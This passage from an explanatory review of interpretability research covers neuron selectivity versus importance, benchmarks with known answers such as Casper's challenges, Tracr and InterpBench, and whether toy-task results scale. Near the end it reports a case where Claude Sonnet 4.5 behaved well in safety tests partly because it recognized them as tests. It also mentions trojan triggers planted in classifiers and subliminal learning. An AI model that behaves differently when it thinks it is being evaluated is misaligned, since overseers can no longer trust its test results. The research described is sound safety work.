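| 4s only | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 3.32 |
| Every digit except 0 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 3.32 |
| Five of the ten digits | 0.38 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A random half of each digit's images | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Mutual information ranks the neuron that responds to five digits above the one that responds only to 4s, while the selectivity index reverses that order. The index also gives a score close to zero to a neuron that detects "not a 0", although that neuron is exactly as informative as the one for 4s.

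### A weak link with importance

Morcos and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet. They set each neuron or filter to zero and recorded how much the loss on test images rose. On MNIST, the rank correlation between selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095, and many highly selective neurons had almost no effect when removed. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so more selective filters tended to matter less. On ImageNet, removing selective filters did no more damage than removing others. Mutual information was also generally a poor predictor of how much a neuron mattered. Morcos and Barrett (2018) wrote in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a summary for general readers, that "cat neurons" were no more important than neurons with a confusing mixture of responses.

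Morcos and colleagues also compared networks that had learned real patterns with networks that had to memorize. They shuffled some of the training labels, so a network could get those images right only by memorizing them individually. Then they removed more and more neurons in random order and measured accuracy on the training images, because no network can predict random labels for new ones. The networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much sooner, though accuracy didn't always fall faster with more shuffling. The likely reason is that memorizing uses more of the network, so a randomly removed neuron is more likely to be one the network depends on.

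Networks trained on true labels showed a similar pattern. Of 200 trained on CIFAR-10, the five that did best on new images withstood random removals better than the five that did worst. Among 192 others trained with various settings, robustness to removal had a rank correlation of 0.91 with test accuracy.

Batch normalization, which rescales each filter's output to a standard range, made networks more robust to removals and made their filters less selective. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective neurons might therefore be harmful. But batch normalization changes a lot about how a network trains, and the lower selectivity could be a side effect.

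### Damage to single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that average accuracy is the wrong measure of a selective neuron's effect. They removed single filters from several networks, including an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Removing one of its filters, which responds to beds, lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a filter that responds to waterfalls cut accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

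With 365 equally common classes, a 50-point drop in accuracy on one class lowers average accuracy by less than 0.14 points. On MNIST, which has 10 classes, the same drop would lower the average by about 5 points, so it would be much easier to notice.

Removing any one of more than half the filters in AlexNet's last convolutional layer lowers accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. We should expect some drops this large by chance, because each class had only 200 test images and Zhou and colleagues took the largest drop across 365 classes. But removing random mixtures of the filters in a layer did less damage to particular classes than removing single filters, so the specialization does seem to belong to individual filters.

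Removing the more selective filters did less damage overall, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but more damage to the class that suffered most. That class isn't always the one the filter responds to most strongly. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the worst-hit class from a filter's selectivity for each class. On filters from new networks, it was right only 38% of the time, though that is far better than guessing among 365 classes.

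Other studies have found similar effects. In a later version of *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation*, Amjad and colleagues cite a case where removing 4 of the 512 filters in a layer reduced recognition of ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that switching off class-specific neurons in a general-purpose audio model made it worse at recognizing anger and happiness in speech, with only minor changes for other emotions. Switching off random neurons had smaller, scattered effects.

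### Comparing neurons from different layers

Amjad and colleagues found another reason why informative neurons can look unimportant. They trained 784-100-100-10 networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with 50 initializations per training setup, and larger fully connected networks on CIFAR-10. They calculated each neuron's entropy, mutual information and KL selectivity on held-out images. They then zeroed neurons one after another, from lowest score to highest or the reverse, and measured the error on test images. For comparison, they removed neurons in random order.

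Amjad and colleagues removed many neurons because these networks had so much redundancy that losing one often made no noticeable difference.

In the first ranking, which combined both hidden layers of the MNIST networks, removing the neurons with the least mutual information did more damage than removing neurons at random, the opposite of what a good ranking should do. The difference was small in networks trained with a penalty on large weights and large in networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. KL selectivity did slightly better than chance on MNIST, but not on Fashion-MNIST.

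Ranking each layer separately usually reversed the result for networks with ReLU neurons. In the first layer of the Fashion-MNIST networks, all three scores predicted importance, though entropy did so less clearly. In the second layer, mutual information still predicted importance in both directions.

A small invented example shows how this reversal can happen:

| Neuron | Layer | Mutual information (bits) | Accuracy lost without it (points) |
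|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.05 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 0.10 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 0.30 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 0.40 | 2 |

Within each layer, the neuron with more information matters more. Over all four neurons, though, the rank correlation between information and accuracy lost is −0.6, because the neurons in layer 2 have more information and matter less. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. If the losses add up, removing the two neurons with the least information (A and B) would lower accuracy by 10 points, while removing C and D would lower it by only 3.

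In the dropout networks, most first-layer neurons had less mutual information than any neuron in the second layer. Removing neurons by a combined ranking therefore eliminated almost the whole first layer before reaching the second. Accuracy collapsed because everything the second layer receives comes through the first.

Amjad and colleagues think that neurons in deeper layers matter less individually because many of them have the same information. In the second layer of the Fashion-MNIST networks, removing the 50 lowest-ranked neurons had a negligible effect. In a 500-neuron layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, they had to remove about 250 of the highest-ranked neurons to destroy accuracy completely, but 100 of those neurons were enough to preserve it. *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, which measures the information in groups of neurons,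 instead reports mostly redundancy in the first layer and mostly synergy in the last, meaning that neurons in the last layer are informative in combination.

Scores for individual neurons can entirely miss synergy, which is information that neurons carry only in combination. For example, two neurons might each be active on half the images in each of two classes, so neither neuron alone gives any information about the class. But if each image of one class activates exactly one of them, and each image of the other class activates both or neither, the pair identifies the class perfectly.

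The results within layers also have exceptions. In the second layer of the Fashion-MNIST networks, removing neurons with low KL selectivity did more damage than removing random ones. This might happen if one class, such as trousers, is so easy to recognize that most neurons get their highest divergence from it. The score would then measure how well neurons detect trousers, and neurons that distinguish shirts from coats could be among the first removed. The results were inconclusive for sigmoid networks and networks with batch normalization.

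Simpson's paradox probably explains only part of the apparent conflict between Amjad et al. and Morcos et al., although Amjad et al. say it resolves the conflict. Morcos et al. also calculated the correlation separately for each layer. On CIFAR-10, most of the negative correlation came from within the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Those networks used batch normalization, so the difference between the papers' results may come more from how the networks were trained than from combining neurons from different layers.

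### Training selectivity up or down

All these studies measured the selectivity that ordinary training produced. A correlation between selectivity and importance can come from something else that affects both, as a neuron's layer does in the example with neurons A to D. Ablating a neuron doesn't show whether its selectivity makes it important either, because the other weights adapted to the neuron during training.

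Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed selectivity directly. They added a term to the loss that training minimizes:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha \times \text{mean selectivity}$$

A negative $\alpha$ penalizes selective neurons and a positive one rewards them. Everything else in training stays the same, so a difference in accuracy must come from the extra term. This comparison gives stronger evidence than a correlation and also tests whether a network has to learn selective neurons.

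Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 copies of each network at each setting. They used CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Network and images | Mean selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.22 | rises from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 times lower | no change |
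| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | about 20 times lower | falls by about 2 points |
| Similar to VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10 times lower | falls by about 1 point |

Raising selectivity was harmful. In ResNet-18, even the smallest reward for it lowered accuracy, and the largest brought accuracy down to about 25%.

A network could avoid the penalty by spreading each class's signal over several neurons, so that no single neuron is selective but a weighted sum of them is. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the most selective weighted sum they could find. That sum's selectivity also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. Information about individual classes has to be available near the output, but not necessarily in single neurons.

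The two-point gain on Tiny ImageNet may have come partly from the penalty making the network less likely to memorize its training images, which is how many kinds of penalty improve accuracy. The other results still show that these networks can do well with much less selectivity than they normally learn.

In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), penalizing class selectivity raised ResNet-18's accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded images from 13.5% to 17%. But it also made networks easier to fool with adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image calculated to cause a mistake.

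It is unclear why networks learn so many selective neurons if they can do without them. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues followed a 50-layer ResNet as it learned ImageNet in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023). Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training images. Over the next few passes, it fell in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

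Ranadive and colleagues then penalized selectivity in the early and middle layers, with $\alpha$ set to −20 instead of the −1 that had worked best on Tiny ImageNet. When the penalty applied from the start of training, the network learned less well and did not fully recover while the penalty remained. When the penalty began after the first pass through the training data, accuracy was almost normal. They suggest that selective neurons provide a crude shortcut early in training, and that those in the finished network's early and middle layers are mostly left over from that stage. Consistent with this, removing the most selective filters from those layers of a finished network did less damage than removing random ones, though in the last group of layers it did more.

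### Explaining a network by its most readable neurons

In a post about these experiments, Facebook AI (2020) compared selectivity to a car's exhaust, which is related to the car's speed but doesn't propel it. They argued that if a network without cat neurons can recognize cats just as well, we shouldn't try to understand networks by studying cat neurons. This is a good argument against the claim that recognizing cats requires a cat neuron. It is weaker when applied to a particular network that has one, because Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet did depend on single filters for some classes, even though another network might not.

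Morcos and Leavitt point out that using one neuron to explain a network assumes that the neuron is responsible for some part of the network's behaviour and that it is typical of the other neurons. Researchers can test the first assumption by removing the neuron, checking each class separately, and comparing the damage with that from removing random neurons in the same layer. To test the second, they also need to study the neurons that are hard to describe.

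AlexNet's bed filter does well on responsibility, since removing it mainly harms the classification of scenes that contain beds. But the network still classified 50.4% of all images correctly without it, and studying the bed filter doesn't explain how.

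## Can a method find the right answer when the right answer is known?

When a removal test contradicts a ranking, either could be wrong, because nobody can look up which neurons the network uses. With a small task, researchers can set part of the answer in advance. Hooker and colleagues did this by making a dataset in which only 4 of 16 inputs were informative.

If researchers write the rule that labels the training data, they know what the network should compute, but training still determines how it does so. If they also control the weights, they know the mechanism, meaning which parts of the network do what. A method can recover the rule without finding the mechanism, or the reverse.

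### A secret rule for MNIST digits

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, published a small convolutional network and challenged others to work out the rule used to label its training data. The rule gave about half of all MNIST images the label 1 and the rest the label 0, regardless of which digit they showed. The network labelled 95.58% of test images correctly. Casper hinted that the rule fits in one sentence and that a certain image of a handwritten 1 might be useful. Casper explains in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that the aim was to test interpretability methods on a problem that their users hadn't picked.

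The rule used the L1 distance between an image $x$ and the handwritten 1, which we can call $t$. This is the sum of the differences between their pixels, ignoring signs:

$$d(x) = \sum_i |x_i - t_i|$$

Images at a small or large distance got the label 1, and those at a medium distance got 0.

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the challenge in May 2023. They began with the last hidden layer, which has 200 neurons feeding two logits, one for each label. Only the difference between the logits affects the decision, so they subtracted one set of output weights from the other. This gave one number per neuron, which measures how far a rise in its activation moves the decision towards label 1.

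Next they looked at the layer as a whole, using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. This let them plot each image's 200 activations as one point in a plane while keeping about 90% of the variation. The points formed a V, with the images that the network labelled 0 at the corner and those it labelled 1 along the two arms.

To find out what the two arms of the V meant, they generated an input image for each of the 200 neurons that activated it as strongly as possible. Most of the recognizable images showed either a 1 or the negative of a 1, dark where the digit would be bright. One arm consisted mainly of activity in the "1" neurons, and the other of activity in the negative ones. All the neurons with any real effect pushed the decision towards label 1, which suggested that 0 was the default answer when neither group responded.

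The hint then became useful. On the plot, the handwritten 1 was the furthest point along one arm. The furthest image along the second arm was a 0, and they learned little from it. But when they inverted the handwritten 1 and fed it to the network, it landed exactly in the direction of the second arm.

They found the formula itself by trial and error, checking how cleanly each candidate separated the two labels and how closely it followed the position of images along the V. The best one was

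$$s(x) = \sum_i x_i\,\big(t_i - \tfrac12\big)$$

with label 0 for scores between two thresholds and label 1 for the rest. About 17,000 of the 60,000 images score above the upper threshold, 14,000 below the lower one, and 29,000 in between. This rule agrees with the network on 96.2% of images. Since the network makes mistakes on more than 4% of test images, even the true rule might not agree with it much more often.

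The formula looks different from Casper's but is nearly equivalent. If every pixel of $t$ were pure black or pure white, $|x_i - t_i|$ would be $x_i$ where $t_i = 0$ and $1 - x_i$ where $t_i = 1$. Adding these up gives

$$d(x) = \sum_i t_i - 2\,s(x)$$

so a high score is the same thing as a small distance. The two rules differ only because the handwritten 1 has some grey pixels. The equation also explains the 0 at the end of the other arm. An image is far from the 1 if it has a lot of ink where the 1 has none, and a large 0 drawn with a thick pen fits that description.

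The idea of two opposite patterns therefore came from individual neurons, the V from the whole layer, and the formula from experiments with images and labels. A ranking of neurons could have separated those that mattered from those that did nothing, but it wouldn't have revealed the rule. The hint also makes this result weaker evidence for the value of studying a network's internals. Casper regretted giving it because someone else used it to find the rule just by trying inputs, although Casper is confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without it.

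### Checking the solution

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn sorted the 200 neurons into 48 that detect the 1, 31 that detect its negative and 121 that do nothing. Their first test, setting a group of detectors to zero, failed. When the negative detectors detect nothing, their effect on the logit difference is below zero, so setting them to zero pushed almost every image towards label 1.

They then replaced each neuron's activation with its lowest value over the dataset, which corresponds to detecting nothing. On images more like the negative, disabling the negative detectors reduced agreement with the original network to 50%, while disabling the 1 detectors had hardly any effect. On images more like the 1, the results were reversed. Agreement probably fell to 50% because the altered network labelled everything 0, which is the original network's answer for about half of these images.

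Their strictest test was causal scrubbing. If an explanation is right, some activations should be interchangeable between images, so the test swaps all of them at once and counts how many of the network's answers stay the same. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn made three kinds of swaps:

- They replaced the activations of the 121 idle neurons with those from any random image.
- Where a detector should be inactive, they used its activation on another image that should also leave it inactive.
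- Where a detector should be active, they used its activation on an image with a similar score $s$.

Between 93% and 94% of the answers stayed the same, as long as the scores in the last kind of swap differed by no more than about 1%. Random answers would have matched about half the time. So the explanation covers most of what the network does but leaves around 6% of its behaviour unexplained.

Casper confirmed the solution and called it a clear win for mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out the algorithms inside networks.

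### A mechanism without the rule

Casper's other challenge used a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which are usually words or parts of words but here were numbers. Its attention heads move information from one position in the sequence to another, and its layers of neurons process the information at each position. Casper's transformer had one attention layer and one layer of neurons. It took two whole numbers $x$ and $y$ from 0 to 112 and returned a label of 0 or 1. Casper trained it on half of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it labelled 98.6% of all pairs correctly.

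The secret rule added up points for each pair and labeled the pair 1 if the total wasn't negative. For example, a pair got 3 points if $x^2 < 200\sqrt{y}$ and lost 2 if $y^2 < 600\sqrt{x}$. Another term depended on the remainder after dividing a whole number by 8.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's second write-up gives a mechanism that looks nothing like this. They first froze the attention heads at their average behaviour, and the network still gave the same answer for 92.9% of pairs. They could then describe most of what it did with four lists of numbers:

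$$\text{label 1 if}\quad f(x) + g(y) > c \quad\text{and}\quad p(x) + q(y) > d$$

Here $f$, $g$, $p$ and $q$ are the network's lookup tables, which give a number for each possible input, and $c$ and $d$ are thresholds. This formula alone reproduces 91.5% of the full network's answers. A causal scrubbing test of the step from the two sums to the answer left about 94% of answers unchanged.

They concluded that nobody could read Casper's rule from the weights because the network had never learned it. Instead, the network had memorized a compressed version of the table of labels and filled in the gaps. Casper accepted this as a solution, but "with an asterisk", because the challenge had been to find the rule. Casper also wanted to know why the network's mistakes cluster near curved boundaries in the table, which the solution doesn't explain.

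Each solution took the pair about 24 working hours, plus a few days for the tests, although both networks were tiny.

One can also know the rule from the start and still not find the mechanism. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained networks from the Alignment Research Center, includes some that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read one number at a time and feed their hidden activations back in at the next step. For a list of two numbers, $a$ then $b$, two hidden neurons are enough. ARC built a version by hand in which they end up with the activations

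$$h_1 = \max(0,\ b - a), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ a - b)$$

The logit for the first position is $h_1 - h_2 = b - a$, and the logit for the second is $a - b$, so the network always picks the position of the smaller number. A trained network with the same layout, which ARC considers fully understood, has ten weights and gets about one list in 13,000 wrong.

For lists of ten numbers, ARC studied a trained network with 16 hidden neurons and 432 weights, which is right 95.3% of the time. A few of its neurons are easy to describe. One holds the largest of the numbers before the latest one, and another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that maximum. But most of the other neurons are densely connected, and ARC hasn't worked out how they operate together. ARC also built a 22-neuron network by hand that gets 99% of lists right, but hasn't managed to match most of the trained network's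 neurons to neurons in the handmade one.

ARC considers a network understood only if an explanation can predict the network's accuracy from its weights at least as efficiently as running it on random lists. By a looser standard, ARC already understands part of the 432-weight network. Other groups publish similar problems. For example, Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* offers small networks trained on tasks such as counting the distinct symbols in a sequence.

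### Compiling a program into a network

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduces a compiler that converts a short program into the weights of a transformer. Because the model is compiled instead of trained, its mechanism is known. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An operation applied separately at each position becomes a layer of neurons, and one that combines information from several positions becomes an attention head.

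One of their programs calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. For the sequence x, a, c, x it works like this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| Is it an x? (neurons) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average so far (attention head) | 1 | ½ | ⅓ | ½ |

The compiled transformer stores 14 numbers at each position. Twelve encode the input, one holds the result of the neurons' step, and one holds the answer. Because each number's role is known, we can check whether a method for finding important components identifies the right ones.

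Tracr gives every variable its own place, which makes the networks it builds easier to interpret than trained ones. Lindner and colleagues say that researchers should treat success on these networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". They add that a method might also fail on them unfairly if it depends on features only trained networks have.

They tried to make the networks more realistic by training them to store the same information in fewer numbers. The network that counts x's could work with 6 numbers per position instead of 14. Another network, which sorts a list, still had almost perfect accuracy after compression, but the average similarity between its layers' outputs and the original ones was only about 0.8, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction. The original network had a separate slot for each place in the sorted list, while the compressed one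 seemed to store the place as a single number, so the program no longer described the network exactly.

### Training a network to contain a known circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 ordinary-looking transformers, each to carry out a chosen mechanism. For 85 of them, the mechanism comes from a program compiled by Tracr. The other uses a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had proposed to explain how GPT-2 small handles the sentences about Mary and John.

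The training method builds on interchange interventions. Suppose the program that counts x's is running on "x a c", for which the right outputs are 1, ½ and ⅓. If we replace its record of which tokens are x's with the record from "a x x", the outputs change to 0, ½ and ⅔. Gupta and colleagues choose a part of the transformer to hold this record, make the same swap there, and train the transformer to produce the same outputs as the altered program.

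This isn't enough on its own, because the rest of the transformer may still contribute to the output. Strict interchange intervention training therefore also swaps activations in the parts that should be unused, and penalizes any change in the output. A third term in the loss rewards correct answers when nothing has been swapped. Training continued until the 16 main transformers passed every swap test on held-out inputs. Without the strict term, parts that should have been unused often affected the output.

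Even after the strict training, unused parts can still affect the output. When Gupta and colleagues replaced these parts with their mean activations, almost nothing changed. Setting them to zero did change some outputs, and in one transformer the typical unused part altered about 75% of outputs. Training had penalized only changes caused by swaps, so an unused part could still supply a constant that later parts relied on. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider setting activations to zero unreliable.

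Gupta and colleagues used the 16 main transformers to compare methods that search for circuits. They measured how well each method separated the connections in the true circuit from the others.

| Method | How it judges connections | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | works backwards from the output, replacing the signal through each connection and discarding those with little effect | among the best |
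| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | averages gradients along a path | no significant difference from ACDC |
| Subnetwork probing on connections | learns which connections to switch off | significantly worse than ACDC, but not than the path method |
| Subnetwork probing on whole components | learns which components to switch off | clearly worse than ACDC |
| Edge attribution patching | uses a single gradient | poor |

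Earlier comparisons had shown no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing, but they covered fewer tasks and mostly used circuits that people had found by hand. Such circuits are a doubtful standard for judging a method, because when Gupta and colleagues checked the hand-found circuit in GPT-2 small, some components outside it had larger effects than some inside it.

The poor result for single gradients looks like the saturation problem from the two-neuron network. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their transformers were very small, possibly because training continued until the transformers passed every test. In Shrikumar and colleagues' MNIST network, by contrast, one gradient predicted the effect of removals as well as a path of gradients did. The low score may therefore reflect how InterpBench trains its networks as much as a weakness of the method.

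This is an example of a general objection to such benchmarks. Researchers who train a network in the usual way can't be sure that it learned the algorithm they expected, as Casper's transformer illustrates. If they force it to use a particular algorithm, the training method may be unrealistic, and a network might never learn that algorithm by itself. So researchers can't just try to raise their score on InterpBench, as they might with accuracy on an image benchmark, because a higher score may not mean a better method. These benchmarks are still useful because they replace a long list of doubts about a method with a narrower one, whether the test networks are realistic enough, and researchers can work on making the networks more realistic.

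Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case test, arguing that a method that can't find the circuits in these small transformers won't give faithful results in large language models. This doesn't quite follow if the method fails because gradients are unusually small, since that may not be true of a large model trained normally. A failure shows that the method can go wrong, but researchers still need to find out whether the cause also occurs in the networks they care about.

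A compromise is to plant a known fault in a network that is otherwise trained normally. Casper and colleagues put 12 trojans into ImageNet classifiers, each a hidden trigger that makes the network give a wrong answer chosen in advance. People then tried to identify the triggers from pictures produced by interpretability methods. With the best existing method, they picked the right trigger out of eight options 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% by guessing. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* reports that an entry in a competition that ended in March 2024 set a new record. Researchers know the trigger but not how the network detects it, so the test can check whether a method reveals a fault but not whether it describes the mechanism correctly.

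### When several explanations pass

Casper's transformer now has at least two right explanations, whereas marking an explanation right or wrong assumes that there is only one. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* disputes the view that the network merely memorized a table. It arranges the labels in a grid with one row for each value of $x$, and finds that the label changes at most twice along any row. Some of the network's neurons push one part of a row towards label 0 or 1, and others push a whole row towards 1. Keeping four of the 1,024 neurons, chosen by hand, and setting the rest to zero reproduced 98.7% of the network's answers. Most of the other influential neurons resemble one of these four, so a different four might have worked as well.

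The two accounts also differ on attention. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn expected to find nothing of interest there, and freezing all eight heads left 92.9% of answers unchanged. Unfreezing just two of them raised this to 98.9%. The accounts may be partly compatible, since one mostly describes the signals that reach the neurons and the other describes the neurons themselves. But the newer account's author points out that if it is right and the older one is wrong, causal scrubbing failed to catch the error.

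In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how common this is by studying networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is on when exactly one of two inputs is on. They looked for explanations made of simple logical operations such as AND and OR.

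Even a single neuron can have more than one reading. Suppose its activation depends on the inputs A and B like this:

| A | B | Activation | Above 0.25? | Above 0.75? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | yes | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | yes | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |

The neuron computes "A or B" if we count it as on when its activation is above 0.25, and "A and B" if we raise that threshold to 0.75. Both descriptions of the activations are correct.

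Méloux and colleagues used two common ways of finding an explanation. The first was to find a circuit, a part of the network that gives all the right answers by itself, and then assign a logical operation to each of its neurons. They found 85 such circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent assignments each, or about 45,500 explanations. The second was to start with a candidate algorithm and look for neurons that behaved like its intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They tried only two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, in 159 different arrangements.

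These totals overstate the number of distinct explanations. Five neurons with three possible readings each give up to 243 combinations, many of which differ only in a detail. Some of the circuits may also reflect redundancy. In the two-neuron network with the capped output, for example, each neuron alone would count as a complete circuit at $x = 1$. Both descriptions are correct, but each leaves out the fact that the other neuron would also be enough.

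As Méloux and colleagues widened the two hidden layers from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. The median found by starting from algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had just one explanation when they started from circuits, and fewer than 2% had just one when they started from algorithms. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, though only up to four operations. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a network trained on more operations has less spare capacity.

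They also trained a larger network, with two layers of 128 neurons followed by three layers of 3, to tell MNIST 0s from 1s. It was too big for a complete search, so they searched only the last few layers and found 3,209 circuits that worked. Each of these, combined with all of the earlier layers, reproduces the network's answers, so the whole network has at least 3,209 working circuits.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because several can be equally simple, and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an otherwise good explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network and give evidence that the parts it leaves out don't matter. InterpBench's strict training imposes a similar requirement on its networks, but setting the unused parts to zero shows that the result still depends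 on how one removes them.

Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. If the goal is only to predict or control a network, any explanation that does so reliably is enough. But reliability isn't enough to identify which neurons the network relies on, because two circuits that give the same answers can consist of different neurons.

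## Does success on a toy task say anything about larger models?

Researchers test interpretability methods on small networks, such as digit readers, because they hope to use them later on large ones, such as language models with billions of weights. In networks that large, nobody can test the effect of removing every possible pair of neurons or list every possible explanation. Researchers disagree about how strongly a good result on a small network suggests that a method will work on a large one.

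### MNIST as an entrance test

The essay *Omniscaling to MNIST* proposes a strict rule for choosing research projects. It assumes that good ideas work at every size of model and on every kind of data, so a method that will work on powerful future systems should also work on MNIST. Under this rule, a researcher should drop an idea if nobody can think of a way to apply it to MNIST, or if it fails there. An idea that works on MNIST may still be bad and needs more realistic tests.

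Toy tasks are attractive partly because experiments on them run quickly. Code published with the essay trains 256 digit classifiers at once, each for ten passes through the data, in 15 seconds on one graphics card. The essay's author also describes three AI safety projects in which MNIST experiments helped.

The first was gradient routing, which controls which parts of a network learn from which training data, so that different parts specialize. The idea came up in the middle of the night and worked on MNIST a few hours later. This result persuaded the team to spend the next few months extending it to language models and to networks that learn from rewards.

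The second project dealt with unlearning, which tries to make a network lose particular knowledge. Two team members took a trained digit classifier and trained it further until its outputs almost matched those of a network that had never seen the digits 2 to 9. But when they retrained it on those digits, it learned them much more easily than the other network did. Its weights still contained information that didn't show in its outputs. Later experiments on language models gave essentially the same result.

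The third project started with a language model. The team had found that training GPT-4 on lists of unremarkable numbers generated by a GPT model could give GPT-4 a preference for a particular animal. They called this subliminal learning and wanted to know whether it happened only in language models. They then reproduced it in MNIST classifiers, first passing on a bias towards answering "0" and later the ability to classify all ten digits.

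These are three successes, picked by somebody who took part in them. We don't know how many other ideas worked on MNIST and later failed, or failed on MNIST but would have worked elsewhere. The same problem applies to the longer list of inventions that started on MNIST or were shown to work there, which includes convolutional networks, dropout and the training algorithm Adam. The essay's author admits that some of the early results on that list now look irrelevant to language models.

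In 2022, the author also used the rule to reject the plan of explaining a network's whole behaviour from its individual operations. The author asked whether the plan would work on MNIST, and it seemed that a small network could classify digits accurately without containing any algorithm that a person would find satisfying. The author decided that the same was true of language models and never pursued the plan. But this was a thought experiment, and the evidence from real networks is mixed. The first-layer weights in 3Blue1Brown's digit reader looked almost random, whereas Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found a readable rule in the network from Casper's MNIST challenge.

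The essay then explains why its assumption is false. Networks learn well by exploiting patterns particular to their data. Language models exploit text being varied, plentiful and made of separate symbols, and an interpretability method may depend on that too. Some things worth studying, such as a model's ability to report on its own internal states, exist only in large models. A researcher who wants to understand one particular language model, or who already gets quick results from experiments on it, has little reason to switch to digits. The author still recommends the rule as a habit of thought, especially for people who expect future AI to differ a lot from today's language models.

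A reader who commented on the essay thinks MNIST is a bad choice even for a first test. Logistic regression nearly solves it, so MNIST networks often don't do anything interesting. A researcher who relied on MNIST would throw away many good ideas that start to work only on somewhat harder problems. Many other ideas work only on MNIST and datasets the reader considers similarly easy, such as CIFAR-10. The reader would use MNIST mainly to check that a program isn't badly broken.

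The point about logistic regression is only partly right for neuron ranking. A linear classifier can do most of the task, but a 784-100-100-10 network has no direct connection from the pixels to the output, so it still has to use its hidden neurons, and there is something to rank. Those neurons may do something crude, though, as in the MNIST network that used ink near the bottom edge as evidence against a 1.

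### Can toy problems lead to useful theories?

Casper makes a different objection in *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, which divides mechanistic interpretability into two steps. Researchers first propose a program that might describe what the network does, then test the proposal. The first step is much like program synthesis, which means getting a computer to write a program that produces given results. Program synthesis is very difficult and doesn't yet scale to large problems. On a toy task, a person can easily write the program, but then there was no need for a neural network. Casper therefore doesn't expect hand-made solutions to toy interpretability problems to help with real ones.

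Casper also complains that researchers rarely explain why they chose a particular toy task, so the published tasks may be those where a method happened to work. Their analyses also take too much expert labour to scale. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, for instance, needed about 24 working hours for each of two tiny networks.

One critic replied to Casper that solving toy problems has very often led to theories that help with real ones, and that a deep understanding of small mechanisms can be useful in ways that are hard to predict. Casper found this plausible but vague, and argued that toy work should eventually lead to tools that engineers would choose over the alternatives. Casper saw no clear trend towards that in six years of research on circuits.

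Interpretability has produced some useful engineering since then. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in December 2025, describes an example from Anthropic. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in safety tests, partly because it recognized them as tests. Researchers found a direction in its activations that represented being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This partly answers Casper's complaint, but it isn't evidence that success on toy tasks carries over to larger models, because the researchers worked directly on the large model.

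The program synthesis argument also applies less to ranking neurons than to explaining them. A computer can calculate conductance for a million neurons, and researchers need a hypothesis only when they describe what the top-ranked ones do. Casper's complaint about selection, however, does apply to rankings. Adamczewski and Park, for example, showed only four filters per dataset to illustrate what important filters look like.

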